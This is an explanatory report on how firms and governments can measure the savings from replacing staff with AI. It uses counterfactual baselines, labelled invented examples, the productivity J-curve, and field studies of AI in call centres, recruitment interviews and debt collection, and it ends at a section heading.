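# Can firms credibly measure what they save by replacing staff with AI?

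## What counts as a saving, and compared with what

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request, and firms buy it largely to do work that their staff would otherwise do. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates that businesses worldwide spent about $37 billion on it in 2025 (quoted in Schatsky 2026, *The AI Value Levers*). Schatsky, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, interviewed thirty executives from his professional network. Of the twenty-two applications they described, 91 percent automated tasks workers had previously done. Some firms have put a dollar value on the work that AI now does or expressed it as a number of employees, and lawmakers have begun to propose taxes and subsidies that would depend on such gains.

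Each of these figures compares what a firm spent with AI to what it would have spent on the same work without AI. The firm's accounts record the first amount but not the second, which economists call the counterfactual.

Engineers who cut the energy use of buildings face the same gap. Rockwell, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *M&V Guidelines*, the US Energy Department's handbook on measuring and verifying such savings, point out that nobody can normally measure a saving directly, because a saving is the absence of a cost. Their answer is to subtract actual use from a baseline and then adjust for whatever else changed. The equivalent for AI is:

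Saving = cost of the same output without AI − cost of that output with AI − AI fees − supervision − one-off transition costs ± changes in quality and revenue

"Cost with AI" means the remaining staff and other running costs. Supervision is the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's output. Transition costs include severance pay, training and installation. The last term is negative if customers get worse service and positive if AI brings in extra revenue.

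Unlike a payroll, AI costs often grow with use, because suppliers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a formal model to show that when workers decide how much to use the AI but the firm pays for it, they generally choose a different amount from the one that is best for the firm. Fees from a small pilot may therefore be a poor guide to fees after a full roll-out. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), another theoretical model, includes high initial development costs, as well as reliability, compliance and reputational risks that can cancel out a lower price per task. Such risks tend to produce rare but large costs, which one good year's accounts can miss altogether.

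### An invented support team

Suppose a firm has a customer support team of 100 people, each costing $50,000 a year. It introduces an AI system, the team shrinks to 70, and the firm announces a saving of $1.5 million, or thirty salaries. Over the same period, customer queries fall from 1,000,000 a year to 900,000 for unrelated reasons, and 90 people could have handled the remaining queries without AI. Pay rises to $52,000 a person. AI fees and supervision cost $0.8 million a year, and the changeover has a one-time cost of $0.3 million.

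| Invented example | As announced | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed without AI | 100 | 90 |
| Cost per person | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Cost without AI | $5.00 million | $4.68 million |
| Payroll with AI (70 people) | $3.50 million | $3.64 million |
| AI fees and supervision | left out | $0.80 million |
| Recurring saving | $1.50 million | $0.24 million |
| One-off costs | left out | $0.30 million |
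| First-year result | $1.50 million gain | $0.06 million loss |

The largest error is the omitted cost, which overstates the saving by $0.8 million. Ignoring the change in volume overstates it by another $0.5 million, because the firm credits AI with replacing ten jobs that the fall in queries would have made unnecessary anyway. Using the old rate of pay in the baseline understates the saving by $40,000, because each of the twenty jobs that AI did replace would by now have cost $2,000 more.

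The remainder is a small difference between two large amounts, so small changes in the assumptions can change it a lot. If an auditor decided that 85 people would have sufficed, the saving of $240,000 would become a loss of $20,000. If average pay rose only because the firm let its lower-paid junior staff go, the missing payroll is 90 people at $50,000, and the saving shrinks to $60,000. A 20 percent tax on the announced figure would be $300,000, more than the entire recurring saving.

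The example assumes that customers are served as well as before. If 1,200 of them left because of bad answers, and each had brought in $200 of profit a year, the whole saving would be lost. The example also assumes that the work is gone and has not moved elsewhere. Five extra people in the complaints department would cost $260,000, and a contractor's invoice might not appear in a payroll comparison at all. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, excludes both problems in its rules for government departments. Under *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), a saving must not harm performance or outcomes, and must not cause unplanned costs elsewhere in government. For instance, a public body that gets its local property tax reduced may not claim an efficiency, because it has saved money at the expense of another part of the public sector.

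A firm can also understate its saving by leaving out the hires it avoided. If queries at the invented firm had risen by 10 percent, it would have needed 110 people without AI, so keeping the team at 100 would have been a real saving even though headcount had not changed. The accounting and consulting firm Aprio told Schatsky that its AI programme frees about 20,000 additional hours of staff time every four months, and that it intends to grow without adding people. If it succeeds, its saving will be the pay of the extra staff it would otherwise have hired.

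### Cashable savings, freed capacity and productivity

A cashable saving lowers actual spending. Freed capacity is staff time that AI releases while the wage bill stays the same. HM Treasury illustrates the difference with two offices that answer queries. In one, automation lets half the staff handle the required 5,000 queries a day, so the budget can fall. In the other, a new computer system lets ten people answer 150 queries an hour instead of 100, but the budget stays the same. The department could have cut spending in the second office by keeping output at 100 and reducing staff, so the difference depends on what managers do with the productivity gain. Schatsky likewise writes that a private firm's costs fall if headcount falls, but that if the firm gives people other work, it gets more output from the same wage bill.

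Putting a price on freed capacity also requires assuming that there is enough work to fill it. If ten people with the new system can handle 150 queries an hour, which would otherwise have needed fifteen, the gain looks like five salaries. But if only 100 queries arrive, the extra capacity sits idle and nobody has gained anything from it yet. Multiplying hours saved by hourly pay ignores this, so the result can be large even when the firm's total spending does not change. The UK government's *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) similarly excludes quality improvements and avoided expenditure from cashable savings because neither reduces a budget.

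Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. In the invented support team, it rises from 10,000 queries per person to about 12,860, or 29 percent, if one counts only the 70 people still on the team. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth that remains after economists subtract the growth of labour, capital and other measured inputs, each weighted by its share of total cost. The AI system counts as an input. The firm uses $4.44 million of staff and AI where it would have used $4.68 million of staff, so its total factor productivity is only about 5 percent higher than it would have been. A press release could correctly quote either percentage, but neither is a saving. The 29 percent would stay the same even if the AI fees doubled and the firm were losing money on the system.

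### Estimating the missing figure

The invented firm knew that 90 people would have sufficed. Real firms have to estimate it, and the most reliable way is a field experiment, which assigns the tool at random within a working business. Suppose the firm gives AI to 50 of its 100 agents at random. Lower demand and higher pay then affect both groups alike, so the cost per query among the 50 agents without AI estimates what it would have been for the others. If withholding the tool is awkward, the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) suggests randomising who gets it first, or who receives training and encouragement to use it. Small groups can still differ by chance. If individual agents' costs typically vary by 20 percent around the average, the gap between two groups of fifty has a standard error (the typical gap due to chance alone) of about 4 percentage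 points, almost as large as a saving of 5 percent. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's guide to evaluation, warns that samples too small for the size of the effect can hide a real effect or suggest one that does not exist. The agents without the tool must also be unaffected by it, which is hard to arrange if the AI takes the easy queries and leaves them the difficult ones.

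Difference-in-differences does without the lottery. It compares the change in a group that got AI with the change over the same period in a group that did not:

Effect of AI = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

The invented team spent $5.00 per query before AI and spends $4.93 now. A sister office without AI went from $5.10 to $5.30. Adding its rise of 20 cents to the first team's $5.00 gives a counterfactual of $5.20, a saving of about 27 cents on each of 900,000 queries, or $0.24 million. The two offices may start at different levels, but the method assumes that without AI their costs would have changed by the same amount on average, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) calls parallel trends. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand, but Roth and colleagues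 note that this check often lacks the statistical power to detect a divergence. The method also fails if work spills over from one office to the other, or if the firm stopped hiring in anticipation of the AI, because the "before" figure then already includes part of the effect. When groups adopt at different dates, the standard regression can give the wrong sign because it uses earlier adopters as a comparison for later ones. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of an AI coding tool, avoids this by fitting a model only to observations without the tool, using it to predict what each adopter would have done without the tool, and comparing the prediction with what happened.

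Many firms give everyone the tool at once and have no sister office to compare with, so they can only compare before and after. Energy engineers have long experience of correcting such comparisons. Early energy contracts compared utility bills, Rockwell and colleagues recount, and ran into trouble whenever a building gained occupants or changed its use. Engineers now use a statistical model to adjust for expected influences such as weather, and list in advance the unexpected events that would justify changing the baseline. A support team would adjust for query volume and list a product recall among the unexpected events. All this depends on good records from before the change, because the old process can't be measured once it is gone. HM Treasury is not quite consistent about the baseline. It expects cashable savings to draw on a counterfactual spending profile, yet defines gross efficiency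 as the difference between what a service costs now and what it used to cost. On that second definition, the invented team's payroll saving would be $1.36 million before AI costs. Correcting that error would depend on a separate rule that a drop in demand below forecast does not count as an efficiency.

Separating AI's effect from everything else (attribution) becomes even harder over time. A firm that adopts AI also reorganises work, buys other software and changes whom it hires. Goldschlag argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the longer a firm has used AI, the less able it will be to distinguish AI's effects from those of these accompanying investments. AI tools also change, so last year's experiment may have tested a product the firm no longer uses.

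### Who wants the number, and when it is credible

The manager who sponsored an AI project would like the saving to look large, unless the finance department will cut the manager's budget by the same amount. Existing shareholders gain from a high figure as long as the market believes it, while a prospective buyer of the shares is better off with one that errs low. Workers facing layoffs have reason to prefer a small saving, but workers bargaining for a share of the gains have reason to prefer a large one. A tax authority would collect more from a levy based on the saving if the figure were too high, and pay out less in subsidies if it were too low. The firm's interests are the opposite, so a company that has announced a large saving to investors may want to report a small one on its tax return.

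So many people have an interest in the savings figure that a firm's sincerity is a weak guarantee of its accuracy. This report therefore calls a figure credible only if an outsider with access to the records could reproduce it. HM Treasury similarly requires savings to be "verifiable by an impartial third party". EVO's *Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018), part of an international protocol for energy savings, also require that a reviewer be able to follow how the data and analysis conformed to the measurement plan. The records need not be public, because an auditor or a tax inspector can see private payrolls and supplier invoices.

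Official figures can fail the test too. By July 2026, the US Department of Government Efficiency had posted savings of $110 billion from ended contracts, grants and leases. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) that some of the estimates were incorrect or lacked supporting evidence. Executives' impressions inherently fail the test. Stefano Puntoni, who co-wrote a survey in which executives rated the returns on their AI spending, told Schatsky that the answers are best seen as reflecting the "vibe".

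The test has to cover the baseline, because anyone with the payroll could reproduce the invented firm's $1.5 million. To reproduce the $0.24 million, an outsider would need the query logs, the supplier's invoices, the supervisors' hours and a rule for how many people a given number of queries requires. The outsider can work out the figure of 90 people if the firm wrote that rule down before the AI arrived, but cannot tell why it was not 85 if a manager chose the number afterwards.

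## Computers in large firms and the productivity paradox

Large firms had been buying computers for decades before economists could find much of a return. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in the *New York Times Book Review* that computers were visible everywhere except in the figures for productivity. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) quotes the surrounding passage, in which Solow noted that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, during what everyone felt was a technological revolution. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

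In 1993 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, proposed four explanations for the paradox, which Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, lists as mismeasurement, lags, redistribution of profits and mismanagement. Each would affect the accounts of an insurer that spends $1 million a year on computers differently. Under mismeasurement, the insurer settles claims in two days instead of ten but charges the same premium, so its accounts show the cost of the computers and no extra revenue. Under lags, the early accounts show the cost of the computers and of training people to use them, and the gain appears years later. Under redistribution, the insurer uses its computers to identify the safest customers and takes them from its rivals. Its accounts show a large gain and its rivals' accounts show a matching loss, so national productivity doesn't change. Under mismanagement, the insurer bought the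 wrong system or never changed the work around it, so its accounts show the costs every year and no gain.

For the first year or two, three of these four sets of accounts look the same, with higher costs and flat revenue. Only redistribution produces an early gain, and a tax authority could tax that gain even though nobody is settling claims more cheaply than before.

### Looking for the return firm by firm

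National statistics lump together firms that used computers well and firms that wasted them, so Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt turned to company records. In *Paradox Lost?* (1996) they took 367 large US firms over the years 1987 to 1991 and estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to what it uses. In simplified form:

log(output) = a + b × log(computers) + c × log(other capital) + d × log(labour)

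The coefficient b is the percentage by which output is higher when a firm has 1 percent more computers and the same amount of everything else. Converted into dollars, it implied about 81 cents of extra output a year for each dollar's worth of computers. This gross return doesn't account for how quickly computers lose their value, but it was large enough to suggest that the gain existed and was hidden in the national figures. The conversion also magnifies errors in b. If a firm's computers are worth 1 percent of its annual output, overestimating b by 0.001 adds 10 cents to the apparent return.

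Differences in management can cause such mistakes. A well-run firm gets more out of its staff and machines, and it may also be quicker to buy computers, in which case the equation attributes the benefits of good management to the computers. *Information Technology as a Factor of Production* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994) had already addressed this with "firm effects", which replace the shared constant a with a separate one for each firm. The estimate then depends on whether a firm's output rises when its own stock of computers does, rather than on whether firms with many computers outperform firms with few. The correction removed as much as half of the benefit that earlier work had attributed to computers, but the effect remained positive. However, firm effects only account for differences that stay constant over time. Because these studies didn't assign computers at random, if a new chief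 executive closes the worst plants and orders new computers in the same year, the equation still attributes the gains from the closures to the computers.

The result that matters most for AI came later, in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003), which followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in output with changes in computers over periods of different length. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment of the same cost should. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, used 600 firms and put the multiple at two to five. Brynjolfsson and Hitt favour the explanation that firms slowly make other investments alongside the computers, mainly in reorganising work, and that conventional calculations leave these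 out. If they are right, the long-run figure divides the combined return on computers and reorganisation by the cost of the computers alone.

Poor records could explain part of the increase. If errors in recording a firm's stock of computers vary as much as the real yearly changes, a one-year comparison recovers only a third of the true effect, because it contains two recording errors and only one year of real change. Over seven years the real changes accumulate, but the comparison still contains only two errors, so it recovers 78 percent. The estimated return more than doubles, even though computers pay off immediately in this example. To produce a fivefold increase, the errors would need about seven times the variance of the real yearly changes. That seems a lot, so computers probably do take some time to pay off. The longer comparison also makes it harder to attribute gains to computers,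 because more else changes at a firm in seven years than in one.

In a 2002 study of the reorganisation itself, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked large US firms how they organised work, for example whether teams managed themselves and who decided how to do a job. They matched the answers to data on computers, skills and output. Computers contributed more to output in firms that had also decentralised decisions. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a study of 6,542 workplaces, points out that the main estimates rest on 250 firms. The estimates also leave open whether reorganising made the computers more productive or whether thriving firms could afford both. Still, the finding fits the case studies and company data that Brynjolfsson and Hitt review in *Beyond Computation*, where they conclude that organisational investments strongly influence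 the value of information technology.

If that is right, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between computers and reorganisation. For example, computers alone might raise a firm's output by 2 percent, reorganisation alone by 1 percent, and the two together by 10 percent. The computers' share would then be 2 points if they are counted first and 9 if they are counted last. The designers of a levy on gains "due to AI" would have to choose a rule for assigning the other 7 points, because more data could not settle the split.

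US productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s, and many economists considered the paradox solved. Acemoglu and colleagues doubted it. They compared manufacturing industries that used information technology (IT) intensively with the rest of US manufacturing. On some measures, productivity had grown somewhat faster in the IT-intensive industries, but not since the late 1990s. Output in those industries had shrunk relative to other manufacturing, and any productivity gains came from employment falling even faster than output. This is hard to reconcile with the view that computers made production cheaper, since cheaper production normally means lower prices and higher sales. The firm-level studies could still be right, because one firm can gain at the expense of another in the same industry, and import competition may have shrunk some industries for unrelated reasons. But some of the lost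 jobs, like ten of the thirty at the invented support team, may reflect lower output.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) turned the idea of slow, unrecorded investment into a formal model. Accountants treat a new machine as an asset and spread its cost over the years of use. They mostly record spending on training, job redesign and new procedures as an expense in the year the firm pays for it, although it too can bring benefits for years. Economists call such spending intangible investment.

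A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities for a given year. Y is the output the firm sells, and X is the labour and capital in its records. N is the value of the intangible assets it builds that year, and R is the value of the services it gets from intangible assets built earlier. Then:

Recorded productivity = Y / X

Full productivity = (Y + N) / (X + R)

The first ratio is lower than the second whenever N/Y is greater than R/X. Recorded productivity therefore understates a firm's true productivity while the firm is building more intangible assets than it is using, because some of its staff are producing output that isn't counted. Once the firm mostly uses what it built, the recorded figure is too high, because those assets are an uncounted input. Plotted over time, recorded productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

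A hypothetical firm records $10 million of inputs and $10 million of output a year. In each of two years, it moves $1 million worth of staff time from normal work to redesigning processes around AI, so it sells only $9 million. From year 3, the staff return to normal work, and the new process adds $0.4 million a year to output for eight years. The redesign earns a respectable but unexceptional return of just over 10 percent a year.

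| Invented example ($ million a year) | Years 1–2 | Years 3–10, redesign works | Years 3–10, redesign fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs (X) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Recorded output (Y) | 9.0 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| New intangible assets, at cost (N) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Services of intangible assets (R) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Recorded productivity | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Full productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

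If the redesign works, full productivity stays constant. The recorded dip of 10 percent reflects the cost of the investment, and the recorded gain of 4 percent reflects its return. A 20 percent levy on recorded gains from year 3 would collect $80,000 a year without accounting for that cost, unless the firm could deduct the shortfall from the first two years.

The last column of the table values the redesign at what it cost, which is correct only if the redesign produced something worth $2 million. If it failed, N should have been zero, full productivity in years 1 and 2 was 0.90, and the accounts that showed low productivity were correct. No one could tell from the books for those two years whether the redesign had succeeded.

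Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the full model to computer hardware and software and calculate that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than officially measured. They infer the missing assets largely from the stock market, where firms with a lot of recorded technology capital sell for more than that capital cost. The estimate therefore depends on investors having valued those firms correctly.

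### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for a J-curve in individual factories. They helped the US Census Bureau write questions on AI for a mandatory survey of manufacturers. According to their companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), the survey covered about 28,500 plants, and 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. This AI predated ChatGPT and was used for tasks such as spotting defects in photographs, predicting when machines need maintenance or forecasting sales.

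The researchers scored each plant on an index of AI use. Among plants similar in size, management practices, workforce education, equipment and other digital technology, those one standard deviation higher on the index had about 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. The researchers also used a second dataset to track roughly 55,000 firms from 2012, when they assume almost nobody used AI, to 2017. Productivity fell by about 2 percent for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Better-run firms probably adopt AI sooner, so the true losses could be larger.

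A third estimate puts the loss much higher, at 44 percent. It uses an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant uses AI but is assumed to have no other connection to its productivity. The instrument was whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise when asked about barriers. Plants whose managers did not name it scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was about 6 percent lower. If AI use explains that entire gap, scaling it up to a full standard deviation of AI use implies a loss of 54 percent in labour productivity, or 44 percent in total factor productivity once capital is included.

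The division also multiplies any error by twelve. Managers of ambitious plants may be more likely to notice that they lack AI experts, in which case some of the 6 percent gap has nothing to do with AI. McElheran and colleagues check this in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant, two groups where managers' answers about expertise do not predict AI use. The productivity gaps there were 2 percent and 1 percent, neither distinguishable from zero. This is somewhat reassuring, but both margins of error also include 6 percent. The 44 percent figure also applies only to the roughly 3 percent of plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise. The abstract of the paper's April 2025 version claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve. The December version drops that phrase from the abstract and presents the instrument as one piece in a "collage of evidence". A loss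 of 1 or 2 percent is the safer figure to use.

The changes inside the plants may be more useful for measuring savings than the size of the loss. By the same instrumental method, AI use reduced employment by about 43 percent per standard deviation, increased the stock of unfinished goods and the number of robots, and cut annual profit by $11.3 million, about as much as the average plant earned. These magnitudes deserve the same suspicion as the 44 percent, but the combination matters because a plant could truthfully announce a much smaller payroll while losing money on the change. At plants more than 25 years old, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning older management routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff. Plants without AI seemed to gain when other plants in the same firm adopted it, a kind of spillover that makes comparisons with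 a sister office unreliable.

McElheran and colleagues conclude that the early losses reflect real disruption and "not just mismeasurement". This J-curve differs from the one in the algebra, where staff were building something useful all along. Output lost to confusion on the factory floor is gone, and later gains have to make up for it.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 did grow faster over the next four years. For each standard deviation of additional AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8 percent, revenue by 0.5 percent and revenue per worker by 0.3 percent. The youngest firms gained most, with about 2 percent extra growth in revenue per worker, compared with an estimated 0.3 percent for a firm aged 25. These figures cover only firms that were still operating in 2021, so if AI helped to put others out of business, their losses are missing. The researchers acknowledge that the later gains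 are less well established than the early losses and are probably overstated. They also don't know the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they can't say when, or whether, the average firm's gains exceeded its losses.

### Telling a slow return from no return

A firm that can't show gains from its AI spending can cite the J-curve as a respectable reason to wait. Researchers also use the J-curve to explain missing gains. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze and co-authors attribute the gap between the gains executives report and those implied by revenue and headcount to delayed revenue.

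In a study of 809 US financial institutions, Kikuchi estimates that return on equity, a bank's profit relative to its shareholders' money, fell by 4.28 percentage points at banks that adopted generative AI. Kikuchi interprets the fall as the start of a J-curve at banks "positioning themselves for future dominance". But the study reports no later rise, and it counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mention certain AI terms, which is a poor measure of what it spent. Kikuchi's theory also predicted that large banks would suffer more because of their tangled old systems. Small banks suffered more, and Kikuchi attributed this to economies of scale. This explanation is very hard to disprove because it fits either result and treats a loss as a sign of later profit.

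When a redesign fails at the invented firm and the firm gives up on it, recorded productivity recovers from 0.90 to 1.00, which a hopeful manager could describe as the upswing. When the redesign works, productivity rises to 1.04. A stricter test for telling a slow return from no return is therefore whether productivity climbs above what it would have been without AI, by enough and for long enough to make up for the dip. The factories have not passed this test yet. In the 55,000-firm panel, sales for a given amount of inputs were about 2.6 percent lower per standard deviation of AI use by 2017, and revenue per worker grew an extra 0.3 percent over the following four years. The two measures differ slightly, but on a rough comparison the surviving firms had recovered about an eighth of the loss.

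Continued investment can explain a dip in a firm's recorded output, but not forever. Suppose the invented firm spends $1 million on redesign every year, and each million adds $0.2 million a year to output for eight years, starting the year after. In year 6, the five earlier projects add $1 million, which cancels the cost of the new one. From year 9, recorded output is $10.6 million, even though the firm is still investing. To stay below its starting point indefinitely, the firm would have to increase its spending by at least about 12 percent every year. That pace is plausible in the middle of a roll-out, but less plausible a decade later.

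The analogy with computers is weakest on how long the intangible assets last. A firm that reorganised its warehouse around a stock-control system in 1990 might have used the same procedures for a decade, but one that rebuilds its support desk around an AI model may have to rebuild it when the next model arrives. If the new process in the table became obsolete after four years, the firm would recover only $1.6 million of its $2 million, even though its accounts would show a productivity gain in each of those years. But many firms can rent AI by subscription and try it within weeks, so for simple uses the dip may be short or absent, which makes a long delay harder to excuse.

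As with the baseline, the test works only if the firm commits beforehand, in this case to which unit cost should fall, by how much and by what date. Without a date, the firm could always treat a shortfall in year 4 as part of the dip instead of counting it against the project.

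## Experiments in customer service, hiring and debt collection

Call centres are among the easiest workplaces to measure the effects of AI in. Software records every conversation, its length, who handled it and often how it ended. A firm that already routes calls automatically can also assign them at random to people or machines. The resulting estimates are much more reliable than any available for factories. But most are estimates of output, and researchers often lacked the other figures needed to calculate savings.

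### From issues per hour to dollars

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American seller of business software. An AI tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The tool used OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and most of the rollout happened in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, well before ChatGPT. The firm had a limited AI budget and only two trainers, so agents on the same team got access in different months, which allowed the researchers to use difference-in-differences.

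Access to the tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour from 1.97 to 2.27, or 15 percent. Cruder comparisons give much larger figures. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, 47 percent more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it, but the first group had already averaged 2.0 without it, and agents get faster with experience anyway. Managers also chose which agents got the tool and when, which could bias the estimate if they favoured their best people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore predicted each agent's access from when the agent's team first got the tool, and the estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues an hour. That makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for the result, but a levy based on the gain could nearly double depending on which defensible method an auditor accepted.

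The gain went mostly to less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, but those with more than a year's experience showed no gain. Average quality changed little. The share of issues resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, and customer satisfaction barely changed, but both measures fell slightly among the most skilled agents.

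To work out what the firm saved, one would also need the following:

| Figure needed | What the study has |
|---|---|
| Agents' pay | No individual pay; managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of it |
| AI fees | A capped budget, but not its size |
| Cost of the changeover | A three-hour training session per agent, without a price |
| Staff turnover | Fewer departures, mainly among newer agents; industry estimates of the cost of each |
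| Query volume and staffing | No data on the firm's overall demand for labour |
| Service quality | Resolution rates and customer satisfaction, without a dollar value |

If an agent costs $10 an hour and resolves 15 percent more issues per hour with AI, each issue takes 13 percent less time and its labour cost falls from $5.08 to $4.41. The firm saves money only if the AI costs less than $1.52 per agent-hour. It could pay up to $3.60 for the least skilled fifth of agents, but any fee for the most skilled fifth would be a loss.

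Pay may also rise with output. If bonuses are 30 percent of an agent's pay and rise in proportion to issues resolved, the saving per issue shrinks from 67 to 47 cents. If all of the agent's pay depends on output, the saving disappears. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba, where the support workers were freelancers paid piece rates. If AI let one of them finish 15 percent more chats an hour at the same rate per chat, the worker would earn 15 percent more an hour and Taobao's labour cost per chat would not change.

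A team of 100 could do its old work with 87 people. Call centres can shrink quickly without severance pay because 60 percent of agents leave each year, according to industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote. At that rate, the team would fall to 87 if the firm left vacancies unfilled for less than three months. But a team that stops hiring soon has few new agents, whom the tool helps most, so the 15 percent gain would shrink too. If the firm kept all 100 agents, the only gain would be freed capacity.

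Lower turnover is a separate benefit. By the same estimates, replacing an American agent costs $10,000 to $20,000, so preventing six departures a year would save a US team $60,000 to $120,000. Most of the agents in the study worked in the Philippines, where the cost is presumably lower.

### AI that conducts job interviews

The GPT-3 tool advised a person who stayed in charge of the conversation. Experiments in which AI handles the whole conversation are rarer. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment contractor that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports that 67,056 applications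 were randomly assigned, including 53,660 in the direct comparison of AI with humans. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and the applicant's test scores, then decided whom to hire.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73 percent of applicants in the AI group and 8.70 percent in the human group, a relative increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive. Few insiders saw this coming: about 60 percent of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

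These percentages count everyone assigned to the AI, including the 5 percent who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine and the 7 percent whose interview had technical problems. Counting only completed interviews can be badly misleading, because applicants who finish may want the job more. In *Better Together* (2025), another hiring experiment, only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview finished it. Letting people choose between the AI and a human also distorts the comparison. At PSG, 78 percent of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. A firm that offered its customers the same choice and then compared results would blame the AI for differences in the cases each group brought.

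The cost figures are much weaker than the hiring results. Jabarian and Henkel warn that the figures are adjusted estimates, not the firm's accounts. They estimate that a human interview in a low-wage country costs $2.48. For the AI, they multiplied a comparable supplier's list price of 8 cents a minute by the median interview length of 9.6 minutes, then marked the result up to allow for other expenses. This gave three possible prices, and they added a set-up fee of $10,000.

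| AI cost per interview | Saving per interview | Interviews needed to recover the set-up fee |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $1.18 | 8,475 |
| $2.06 | $0.42 | 23,810 |
| $3.03 | −$0.55 | never |

An experiment with tens of thousands of applicants can therefore support a finding of either a saving or a loss, depending on the supplier's price, which the researchers had to assume. A tax inspector with the supplier's invoices could quickly check that price.

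The recruiters' time would be harder to measure. The comparison covers the interviews but not the review afterwards, when recruiters have to read or listen to interviews they did not conduct. Among people the firm hired remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group. Most of that time may be waiting rather than work. But if a human interview also lasts 9.6 minutes and review costs the same per minute, five extra minutes of review per AI interview would cancel the whole $1.18 saving.

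The extra hires may be worth more to the firm than the savings on interviews. Per 1,000 applicants, the AI saved at most $1,180 and led to about ten more offers. If each additional offer was worth more than about $115 to PSG, most of its gain came from placing more people, and a levy on replaced labour would not capture that part.

### AI that collects debts

In one debt collection experiment, AI callers did worse than the people they replaced. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large Chinese online lender that introduced AI callers in 2018 to cut labour costs. Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers handled half of these debts from the second day after the due date. AI callers handled the other half for four days before humans took over.

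The researchers measured total repayments, discounted for delay, as a share of the amount overdue. The AI collected 9 percentage points less than humans on its first day and was 12 points behind by day 5. Once humans took over, the gap narrowed to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

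Inexperienced human callers and weekend callers also collected less at first, but those gaps closed almost completely. Choi and colleagues therefore suspect that contact with an AI does unusual damage. But they note that none of the human callers were as ineffective as the AI, so an equally ineffective human might have done the same harm.

A second comparison uses the lender's limit of 300 yuan (about $42). The lender left debts up to that amount with the AI permanently, while human callers took over slightly larger ones within six days. The gap between debts just below and just above the limit was 9 points after a month and 5 points after a year.

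They then subtracted callers' salaries, including those of the humans who later worked on the AI's cases. For debts around 300 yuan, the AI's results became statistically indistinguishable from the humans' after about eight months. For the larger debts, weighted by the money owed, the AI was still behind after a year by 0.39 percent of the overdue amount, or about 4 yuan on a typical late payment of 1,128 yuan. Even though humans had made up most of the AI's shortfall on those debts, the lost repayments exceeded the saved salaries, so counting only the callers' payroll would have wrongly shown a saving.

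Neither result is complete. The calculation leaves out what the lender spent on recruiting, training and managing its more than 2,000 callers, and on their pensions. Including those costs could put the AI ahead, because the margin is only 0.39 percent. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the AI software and the payments that borrowers missed later, which would put the AI further behind.

### When the gain is in sales

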